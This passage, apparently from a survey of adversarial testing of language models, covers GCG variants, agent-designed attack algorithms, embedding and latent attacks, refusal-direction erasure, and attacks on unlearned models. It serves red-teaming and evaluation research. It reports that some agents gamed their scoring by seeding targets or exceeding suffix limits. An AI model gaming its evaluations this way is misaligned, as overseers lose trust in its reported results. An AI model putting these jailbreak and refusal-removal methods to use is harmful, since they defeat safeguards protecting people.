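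Later methods reduce this loss by making the blends gradually sparser. One, ADC, starts with a spread of weights at each position and narrows it towards a single token as the model produces more of the target correctly. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published attack algorithms on forcing models to produce random text, where lower losses are better. On this task, ADC averaged 4.47, close to the 4.43 of GCG, which swaps tokens, while the earlier relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA were both above 11.

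Even a prompt made of real tokens may be impossible to type. Software splits text into tokens by fixed rules, and a search can find a sequence of tokens that those rules would never produce. If the vocabulary has a token for "notable", typing the word may never produce "not" followed by "able". *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing model robustness, includes checks for this because other toolboxes had let through attacks that worked as token sequences but could not be triggered by any text input. An auditor who wants to claim that a user could cause a failure should convert the prompt to text and back to tokens before testing it.

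### Newer versions of GCG

Most white-box prompt attacks are still based on GCG. *FlashRT* (2026) reports that the leading attacks mainly rely on GCG or a common implementation of it, and so need a lot of computation and memory. Variants of GCG change the target text, how the search uses past gradients, how many tokens it changes at once, or how it allocates computation.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, changed the last of these. Ordinary GCG follows one suffix for 500 rounds, and a swap that looks best early on may lead to a poor result. Their method runs ten short searches and continues four of the results, for the same total of 500 rounds. Its new selection rule judges suffixes partly by the requests on which they do worst, so that easy requests don't dominate the average. Success on Llama 2 rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. The selection rule contributed to this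 gain along with breadth, since versions that used the rule at only one of its two stages reached 55.0 and 65.2 per cent.

The success rate also depends on where the added tokens are placed. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised tokens to go before the request instead of after it. This raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45 to 60 per cent but lowered it on a Mistral model from 94 to 71 per cent. On Vicuna, optimising a prefix and then trying it both before and after the request gave the best result, 99 per cent. A test that tries only one position can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

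Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack on the same model. A variant called I-GCG succeeded 100 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but 29.8 per cent in Xiao and colleagues'. The first comparison used a separate suffix for each request, while the second optimised one suffix on 20 requests and scored it on 200. The two also used different benchmarks. Both figures are valid, but they give very different impressions of how safe the model was.

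### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

If small changes to the optimiser matter this much, an auditor needs to know whether a better optimiser would have found more. *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised) tests this by having AI agents improve the optimiser. The agents had the code and results of the 33 earlier methods and a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. In each round, an agent read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm to search for attack prompts, ran it and used the score to plan the next one.

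In the main experiment, each target was ten tokens drawn at random, and the algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make the model output them, with no other request in the prompt. Random targets keep the algorithm from exploiting anything peculiar to harmful requests, such as a model's tendency to keep agreeing once it has started. The compute budget was 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, similar to a standard GCG run and enough for roughly 300,000 forward passes of a model with seven billion weights.

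Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, ran 100 experiments. It started on Qwen-2.5-7B and moved to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B when progress stalled. For comparison, the experimenters ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, on the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials for each, all on Qwen.

Optuna's best loss was 1.41. Claude beat that in its sixth experiment and had reached 0.12 by the 82nd version. If these losses are averages per token, as the published algorithms suggest, the typical probability of each target token rose from about 24 per cent to about 89 per cent.

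The tenfold figure describes performance on one model, with the targets that the agent used during development. On new targets, the results were more mixed:

| Model | Standard GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Claude's version 82 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B (not used in development) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
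| Llama 3 8B (not used in development) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

Tuned I-GCG had the best average of the earlier methods. Claude's version beat it by a factor of eight on Qwen, but did worse on Llama 2 than both tuned I-GCG and standard GCG. The Llama 2 comparison should have favoured the agent, which had used that model in 44 of its 100 experiments, while Optuna had never tuned on it. The new algorithm is better on average, but an auditor who replaced GCG with it would have got a weaker test of Llama 2.

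*Claudini* also tested the algorithms on two realistic tasks. In one, the agents developed their methods against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it classify a harmful message as safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best new method succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier one. A separate run that started from scratch reached 75 per cent, so the gain doesn't seem to be due to chance. But the paper reports no Optuna tuning for the earlier methods on this task, and tuning might have closed some of the gap. The test also measured only whether the filter misclassified the requests, not whether a model behind it could answer them.

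The other task was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model is reading for someone else. Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained to ignore such instructions. Algorithms from the random-target experiment made it output a harmless word of the tester's choice in all 50 test cases, while the best Optuna-tuned method succeeded in 82 per cent. Only the search method carried over from the earlier experiment, since the algorithms still had full access to Meta-SecAlign's gradients and built a new suffix for each case. They also worked on token sequences without checking that these would survive conversion to text, so some of the successful suffixes may be impossible to type.

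Most of the gains came from recombining old ideas and adjusting settings. Version 82 combines ADC's gradual narrowing of blends with a gradient-rescaling method used in I-GCG. It is one of 46 variants that differ only in their settings. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a stalled search improve again, such as changing a few tokens at random.

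The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier work. Claude's best loss was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. GPT-5.5 got 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Even with the library, GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best Optuna-tuned method.

Some of the apparent progress was cheating. GPT-5.5 started the search with the ten-token target already in the prompt, which was possible because the prompt had room for 15 tokens. That lowered the loss without improving the optimiser, and the experimenters excluded it. In one of the safeguard runs, Claude ran out of real improvements, then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and started each search from the previous answer. This sharply improved its development score but not its results on new requests. Auditors who use agents this way will need to hide some test cases from them.

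*Claudini* proposes attacks tuned by agents as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The case for this is strong. If merely recombining published methods can raise attack success from 48 to 80 per cent, a low success rate for standard GCG is weak evidence that a model is robust. Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after adapting four kinds of attack by hand to 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

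### What a successful attack proves

A model may begin its reply with the target text and still not help. Xu and colleagues describe replies that agree at first and then refuse, and replies that only look harmful, such as a program that names a dangerous function but implements it safely. Their attack adds penalties for both kinds of reply.

How testers score the replies can greatly change the result. A simple method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG had a 93.3 per cent success rate by this method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, but 62.6 per cent when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were actually harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that an optimised attack can fool an automated judge as well as the model, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

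Even a reply that a judge calls harmful may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this by making a model refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and then checking whether its answers are correct once an attack gets past the refusal. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ original accuracy

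Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right before anyone trains it to refuse them. An attack then makes the refusing version answer all 100, but only 60 of the answers are right. The attack success rate is 100 per cent, and the tax, the proportion of the original accuracy lost, is 25 per cent. An auditor who measured only the success rate would overestimate what an attacker could get from the model.

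The loss of capability that jailbreaks cause seems to be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied 28 attacks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to think. Losses persisted on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and early tests on agentic tasks also showed substantial losses. The study covers only one family of models, but it shows that developers have to measure what a jailbroken model can do rather than assume it will be incompetent.

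*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the suffix with the lowest loss may fail to produce a jailbreak, because the loss measures only the probability of the target opening and not the text after it, which is what the auditor cares about.

### Language models as attackers

The main alternatives to gradient attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target model's reply and revises the prompt. TAP does the same with a branching set of prompts and discards the unpromising ones. These attacks need no access to weights, and they produce the kind of readable text a real user might write.

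Attacks that don't use gradients can also be much faster and cheaper. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a successful attack on Vicuna, while GCG with default settings took 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of memory on a specialised processor. But a single figure for computing effort can mislead, so *AdversariaLLM* separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies. Nearly all of GCG's effort goes into the search, while some other attacks barely search and instead sample many replies.

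Xu and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on three open models. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Attack | What guides the search | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Gradients | 98 | 92 | 54 |
| I-GCG | Gradients | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TAO-Attack | Gradients | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR | A language model | 94 | 90 | 10 |
| TAP | A language model | 94 | 92 | 4 |

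Gradient attacks do about as well as PAIR and TAP on the two models that are easy to attack, but much better on Llama 2, which is harder. However, all three targets are old, and the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a gradient attack. PAIR and TAP also depend on the attacker model, so the same methods might do better with a more capable one.

Nasr and colleagues used a stronger kind of language-model attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to write better prompts. They report results for both this attack and a gradient attack on only one defence, a protective system prompt called RPO. The trained attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the gradient attack 96 per cent. Despite this near tie, they call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable,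 Harmful* (2026) describes gradient searches as inefficient and favours training an attacker model once and using it on many requests.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* found that no single attack worked best on every model. GCG was the most effective on Vicuna, while PAP, which has a language model rewrite the request in persuasive terms, worked better on Zephyr, another open model.

A simple filter can also detect gibberish suffixes. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) tested a filter that blocks improbable sequences of words, and it cut GCG's success rate to almost zero. The researchers then adapted the attacks to produce only text that would pass the filter. Most attacks then had success rates below 50 per cent on models with safety training. The two strongest were GCG and a random search that uses no gradients, so gradients were useful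 under this restriction but not essential.

The random-target results in *Claudini* help explain why comparisons disagree. Four of the 33 methods used no gradients, and their average losses were between 10.5 and 15.7, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so these methods did little or no better than guessing. One of them was an adapted version of the same random search that rivals GCG at jailbreaking. When the target is arbitrary text, a search has little besides the gradient to guide it. But many prompts can get a model to comply with a request, and people and language models can already make good guesses about what those prompts look like.

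This fits Casper and colleagues' point that gradient searches find odd strings that people would miss. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) notes that language-model attackers often miss the precise token-level changes needed against well-defended models. Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger is the extreme case of such a search. Gradient searches have a poorer record with suppressed knowledge, and GCG has recovered little from models trained to forget a subject.

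Newer models also resist the standard version of GCG better than the models researchers developed it on. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that it succeeded on only 4.0 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o, but on 12.3 per cent of coding prompts. A survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) finds that recent models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than earlier ones but remain vulnerable to optimised attacks. An auditor with full access to such a model would still be unwise to rely on software alone. When Nasr and colleagues tested the same selection of defences with an automated search and a group of human testers, the search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

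## Tests that perturb embeddings and activations

GCG needs hundreds of thousands of forward passes because its result must consist of real tokens. Without that requirement, an auditor can follow the gradient directly, adjusting embeddings or activations in small steps until the target output becomes likely. This takes much less compute, but the meaning of a success depends on how large a change the auditor allows and whether the same change has to work on more than one prompt.

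### The constrained attack

The auditor picks a layer and adds a perturbation *d*, a vector of the same length as the activation, to the residual stream there. The later layers then run as usual on the altered numbers. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the target most likely without exceeding a chosen size:

minimise loss(*h* + *d*, target), subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

Here *h* is the original activation, ‖*d*‖ is the length of the perturbation and ε is the limit. The usual method is projected gradient descent, the same one that works on images:

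1. Start with *d* at zero.
2. Run the model forward, compute the loss, and run the backward pass as far as the chosen layer.
3. Move *d* a step in the direction opposite to the gradient.
4. If *d* is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the activation has only two numbers, the limit is 0.1 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With a step size of 0.1, step 3 moves *d* from (0, 0) to (−0.3, −0.4). That has length 0.5, five times the limit, so step 4 divides both numbers by five and leaves *d* = (−0.06, −0.08). The same first-order estimate that GCG uses gives the predicted change in the loss:

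(3 × −0.06) + (4 × −0.08) = −0.5

This perturbation has the largest predicted fall of any within the limit, because it points directly opposite the gradient. The real fall may be smaller, but the auditor can take the gradient again at the new point. If it is (4, 3), the next step moves *d* to (−0.46, −0.38), and shrinking it to fit the limit gives about (−0.077, −0.064). The perturbation is no longer than before, but its direction has improved.

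A perturbation limit of 0.1 can be strict or loose, depending on the scale of the activations. It is small relative to an activation of (20, 10) but much larger than one of (0.02, 0.01), and the entries of a real residual stream can differ in scale. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried a distance measure that corrects for this and saw no clear difference in their results. They also kept each perturbed entry within the range that the unperturbed activations covered in the same batch, to make the attack less likely to produce states irrelevant to the model's normal work. This partly answers the objection that no prompt would produce such activations, but entries that are each within the normal range can still form a very unusual combination.

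### Choosing the layer and the prompts

A perturbation of the embeddings passes through every layer, so the model processes it much as it would process an unfamiliar word. By a later layer, the model has already computed part of the prompt's meaning, and an attack there can alter the result directly. The best layer to perturb is hard to predict. In their experiments on text, Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried several layers and settled on layer 3 of 24 in one model and layer 4 of 32 in another.

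In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) usually got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. They perturbed the positions that held the prompt but not those that held the answer.

The auditor must also decide whether to fit a perturbation to one prompt or to many. The second kind, a universal perturbation, minimises the average loss over a whole set:

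minimise the average of loss(*hᵢ* + *d*, targetᵢ) over all prompts *i*

Each prompt has its own activation *hᵢ* and may have its own target, but the perturbation *d* is the same for all prompts. A perturbation that works on many prompts is less likely to be forcing stored text. If it makes the model with English-only instructions answer in French, even on questions the optimiser never used, it probably acts on whatever controls the model's choice of language.

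### Embedding attacks on open models

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested a very permissive version of the attack. They placed adjustable vectors after the prompt's embeddings and set no limit on the vectors' size, because they wanted to study the worst case. At each step, they moved every number in the vectors by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction, as in the fast gradient sign method. They did not project the vectors back, so a hundred steps of 0.1 could move a number by as much as 10.

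Like GCG, the embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues aimed for an agreeable opening to a reply. When they fitted a separate attack to each harmful request, it succeeded every time on all five chat models in their main comparison. Two of these models had "circuit breakers", a defence that trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content. Three attacks that used real tokens, including GCG, never succeeded on the Llama 3 model with this defence. The embedding attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, and the real-token attacks took between 3.5 and 37 minutes. The scoring was generous, though, because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's output 20 times during each optimisation and counted the attack as successful if any check found a harmful reply.

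The universal version is better evidence that the models already had the behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues optimised it on half the requests and tested it on the other half, where it succeeded 91.6 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and at least 96 per cent on the two models with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps on examples of harmful dialogue reached 88.8 per cent. The universal attack matched that after nine steps, used less memory and needed no harmful examples. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning recipe, and a better one might have closed the gap.

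Rounding the vectors to the nearest real tokens destroyed the attack, but Schwinn and colleagues found an indirect way to use a perturbation to produce prompts that someone could type. They asked the perturbed Llama 2 to write jailbreaks for requests it had not seen, a task the unperturbed model generally refused. With 200 attempts per request, the resulting prompts worked for 43.6 per cent of the requests.

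The experiment more relevant to an auditor looking for dormant knowledge used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the books and optimised the attack to produce replies whose openings did not contain the answers.

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5 |
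| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, a separate attack on each question | 25.5 |
| Unlearned model, one universal attack | 30.9 |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question, no attack | 27.8 |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2 |

The optimisation did not use the answers, so it could not have stored them in the perturbation. The universal attack also outperformed the separate ones, and attacks with one vector did at least as well as those with 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that an attack with too much freedom becomes very good at making the model produce the agreeable opening, but the model then fails to give the answer that should follow. An attack optimised on a quarter of the questions still scored 28.6 per cent on the rest.

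Sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question, with no access to its activations, recovered nearly as much as the universal attack. The difference was 3.1 points, or less than two questions out of 55. The attack's score also does not mean that it restored nearly all of the original model's knowledge, because the original model had only one try at each question.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues later examined the same unlearned model in a chat format and recovered all the supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing the questions by hand. The model was therefore a poor test of whether an attack could reach well-hidden knowledge. They also found that soft tokens can extract facts from models that never learned them, which made embedding attacks much less credible as a test of unlearning. This criticism applies most strongly when the target text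 contains the answer, as it did in their experiments, and less to the neutral openings that Schwinn and colleagues used. But Schwinn and colleagues had no control model that had never learned about Harry Potter. They also did not check whether the replies to harmful requests were correct, so their success rates of 100 per cent measure compliance, not capability.

### An attacker that reads activations

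Gradient attacks need a target text or at least a differentiable score. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tried a form of internal access that works for any behaviour a program can score, even if the score isn't differentiable. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to train small networks to attack GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. Each attacker received ten tokens of text and produced a perturbation to those tokens' activations at layer 4. GPT-2 then continued the text for 15 tokens, and the attacker's reward depended on how toxic a separate classifier judged the continuation.

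Nine of the attackers received only an encoding of the text, and another nine also received GPT-2's activations. The second group learned faster and was clearly ahead after 90,000 training steps, but by 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally well. Casper, Killian and colleagues call the improvement on language models "only modest". They found a much larger improvement in a simulated football game, where attackers with access to their opponent's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the others did after 50 million.

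All 18 attackers on GPT-2 could change its activations, including the nine that the experimenters called black-box, and none used gradients from GPT-2. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker who can already change activations gains from reading them too. It doesn't compare latent attacks with prompts, or gradients with trial and error. On this language model, reading activations made attackers faster, which might matter to an auditor with a small budget, but the others eventually did just as well.

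### Training against latent attacks

Developers can also use latent attacks to train a model. In latent adversarial training, an attacker perturbs the activations to make the model fail, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of the perturbation:

minimise over the weights: the largest loss(*h* + *d*, correct output) for any ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

The two searches alternate. One finds a harmful perturbation for the current weights, and the other then takes a training step with that perturbation applied.

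Training against latent perturbations is relevant to auditing because it may weaken failures that nobody triggered during training. For example, a developer who does not know the trigger for a planted backdoor cannot include it in the training. If the training weakens the backdoor anyway, the perturbations probably activated some of the same internal mechanisms as the trigger. That would support the idea that latent attacks can reach failures for which an auditor has no prompt.

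Casper, Schulze and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model and then trained it further on clean data. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input (or on the embeddings, for text) and with random noise. On an image classifier, latent attacks gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and resistance, both to the backdoors and to 18 types of attack not used in training.

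The results on Llama 2 7B Chat were less consistent. Latent attacks removed backdoors better than embedding attacks when the training data came from one dataset, but worse with another, even though the backdoors were identical. In some runs, further training entrenched the backdoors, whether it used latent attacks, embedding attacks or random noise. Casper, Schulze and colleagues picked the layer to attack by hand, and warn that latent attacks at the wrong layer can do worse than ordinary adversarial training.

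Their attacker only tried to make the correct output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues gave theirs a specific bad output to aim for, which requires the developer to know roughly what the failure looks like but not what triggers it. They used five models from an earlier study, which had planted backdoors that made the models help with harmful requests. DPO, a standard method of training on preferred and rejected replies, did little to remove the backdoors. Adding latent attacks to DPO greatly weakened the backdoors in all five models, even though the training data contained no triggers. For one model, the average safety score of its replies to prompts with the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 after DPO alone, and to 2.5 after DPO with latent attacks.

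They also trained models to withstand jailbreaks. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, on Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | After refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply for it | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with a long series of examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
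| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

The training in the last column included none of the attacks in the table, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar ones. The training also slightly lowered the score on a test of general knowledge, from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. It combined embedding attacks with latent attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for this model with embedding attacks alone, so the table does not show how much the latent attacks contributed.

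Suppressed knowledge was harder to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues used parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to measure what unlearned models retained. They retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the unlearned material. On average this closed 74.7 per cent of the gap in scores between the unlearned and original models, or 59.9 per cent if the unlearning had included latent attacks. Two examples hold very little of what the test covers, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights, and latent attacks had made it less accessible without removing it.

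All the language models in these two studies had fewer than 10 billion weights. At that scale, latent attacks seem to trigger some failures that the developer has no prompt for, particularly when the developer can describe the bad output. But the attacks are unreliable, so if an auditor perturbs one layer and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no such failures.

### The refusal direction

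Averaging activations can produce a useful perturbation without an optimiser. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded a chat model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and position they examined, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average to get a candidate direction. They then kept the candidate that best controlled whether the model refused.

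Adding the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous. Erasing the direction made models comply with many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Erasing a direction means removing the part of each activation that lies along it. For example, if the direction lies along the first axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues reported both effects in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

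The result from Arditi and colleagues is some of the clearest evidence that refusal can hide a capability without removing it. They chose no target text, computed the direction from instructions alone, with no harmful answers, and used the same direction for every request. The forced-output objection is therefore weak here. One fixed direction could not contain the details of a hundred different replies, so those details must have come from the model.

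The edit barely affected the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, on which every model did slightly worse. Some of its questions are close to subjects that models tend to refuse to discuss.

Erasing the direction did not always produce compliance. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 22.6 per cent of test requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9 per cent without it. The judge assessed whether the replies were harmful but not whether they were accurate.

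In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP questions, which have known answers, so they could check accuracy. They removed the answer options and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question several times. The models refused many of the questions, Llama much more often than Qwen. When the researchers restored the options and told the models to answer with a letter, the models almost never refused. They were about as accurate on questions they had refused in open form as on questions they had never refused.

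Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely Llama's activations lined up with the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. Questions that the model mostly refused in open form scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions with multiple-choice options scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. This format seems to have kept the refusal signal from forming, although the same measurement on Qwen was too noisy to confirm this.

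An auditor can add four answer options to a question without access to the model's internals. This change of format can therefore reveal knowledge that the model merely refuses to share, as erasing a direction from its activations would, at least when the auditor has questions with known answers. But picking the right option is easier than writing a full answer, so a multiple-choice score may overstate how much help the model could give.

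The refusal direction also allows a rare comparison between a latent perturbation and a prompt. Arditi and colleagues added an optimised suffix of the kind GCG produces to harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The optimised suffix, which someone could put in a prompt, therefore had much the same internal effect as an edit to the activations. The safety-factor argument depends on this similarity, but the comparison covers only one suffix on one small model.

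### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and said it was unclear what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" more than refusal. Researchers have since questioned whether there is only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, and reported that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single direction that controlled refusal in small Qwen models, but found one in a model from another family.

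In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. On Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed in wording, such as whether the model cited its policies or said it didn't understand.

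In a mixed set of prompts that three models had refused, erasing the main safety direction ended between 2 and 14 per cent of the refusals, depending on the model. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together ended between 70 and 87 per cent. An auditor who erases one direction and finds that the model still refuses may therefore have erased the wrong one, so the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

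The signal may also be spread through the model. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) changed GCG's goal from producing a target text to suppressing the refusal direction inside Llama 2 7B. Suffixes worked better when the search suppressed the direction at all layers and positions than when it concentrated on the most influential place. Larger models resisted these attacks, but the searches were short, so a longer one might have succeeded.

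*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) examined whether refusal has become harder to erase, as it should have if newer safety training spread it more widely. The paper compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models and found no uniform trend. After edits that erase directions, the difference between the newer and older model in the share of harmful test prompts refused ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher. With a method that optimises the edit instead, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. For Gemma, whether the newer model refused more or less than the older one after direction-based edits depended on which set of harmful prompts Young used. An auditor who relied on a single method and a single set of prompts could therefore have concluded either that refusal had become harder to erase or that it had become easier.

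## Experiments on models trained to forget dangerous knowledge

Unlearned models are better than ordinary models for testing attacks, because the experimenter still has the model from before the unlearning and can measure how much of the lost score an attack restores. If the original scores 70 per cent on a biology test, the unlearned version 26 and the unlearned version under attack 66, the attack has restored 40 of the 44 lost points. When an attack raises an ordinary model's score by five points, nobody can tell how much more the model knows. Che and colleagues therefore used unlearned models to compare tampering with prompting, and that comparison is the main evidence for the safety-factor argument.

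### The WMDP-Bio test

The usual measure is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, whose questions each have four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of facts that are harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A high score doesn't show that a model could help anyone in a laboratory.

A model can also beat 25 per cent without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so an attack that taught a model this habit would appear to recover 21 points of knowledge. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other, called a cloze test, hides the list of options and compares the probabilities the model assigns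 to each answer separately. Che and colleagues used the ordinary version, so their results are most convincing where scores rise well above 46 per cent.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to forget hazardous biology. Each method used 1,600 passages of hazardous biology to forget and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia to retain. They saved a copy of the model at eight points during training with each method, which gave 64 models, and added one that other researchers had published.

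The methods suppress knowledge in different ways. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. RMU pushes those activations towards a random vector. ELM trains the model to imitate a model without knowledge of the subject. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to resist them.

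A model that has forgotten everything would also score 25 per cent, so Che and colleagues rated each method by how selective it was:

unlearning score = (fall on WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio score − 25)

General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams and a test of written answers, and the written test makes up half of it. Representation rerouting lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 44 points and general ability by 1, so its unlearning score is 43 ÷ 45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 42 and 38 points, so its unlearning score is only 0.09.

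They then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on every model. The prompt attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, a search guided by how probable the text is, a version of PAIR, and a handwritten prompt. The tampering attacks were perturbing the embeddings, perturbing the activations at layer 5, pruning the least important 15 per cent of the weights, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one that adjusted all the weights and one (LoRA) that trained a small set of added weights.

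The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

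With representation rerouting, the best of the five prompt attacks raised the score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. An auditor with only the prompt attacks would have concluded that the method had removed nearly all the knowledge. With ELM, tampering restored the original score.

TAR seems to be the exception, but its model had trouble writing fluent text, and its score on the written test fell from 78 to 12 out of 100. Its low score after tampering may be due as much to general damage as to resistance to attack.

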